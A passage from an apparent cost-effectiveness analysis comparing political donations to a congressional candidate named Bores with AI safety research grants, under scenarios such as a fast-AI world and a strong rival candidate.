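| Neyman's model | 10 | 3.3 |
| Lasher is three-quarters as good as Bores | 2.5 | 0.8 |
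| Fast world | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Fast world, and Lasher is three-quarters as good | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Fast world, and government decisions matter four times as much | 10 | 3.3 |

Reversing the answer for a December gift takes both a fast world and a good rival candidate, while either one is enough for an April gift. The April column assumes the seat kept its original value. If the threat from Leading the Future had doubled the value of a win, the 0.8s would rise to about 1.7. Donors who share Neyman's wider hopes for the future start from 25 instead of 10. For them, only an April gift in a fast world with a good rival falls below 1.

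The last row also depends on why the government's decisions matter more. If AI has simply become more dangerous, good safety research is worth more too, and the political gift doesn't regain its full lead. But research may lose value because there is less time for it. If a fast world halved the value of a research grant, every figure in the fast-world rows would double.

A larger role for Bores could also make up for the lost influence. Members of Congress under pressure to act on AI might rely heavily on the one colleague who understands it. But Bores would have to make Congress 8% better, about as much as 43 average members would, to restore the original value at the original stakes. Pressure to act would also lead other members to hire their own experts, which would make Bores less unusual.

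If AI progress is fast, money spent on people who already hold office loses less of its value than money spent on electing new candidates. Sitting members of Congress don't have to win a first election or rise to a higher job before they can help. In October 2025, Neyman ranked building relationships with them as the next-best political option, two to three times worse than giving to Bores. If the value of those relationships only halves, in line with Congress's share of influence, while the value of electing Bores falls to a quarter, then giving to Bores is only 1 to 1.5 times as good.
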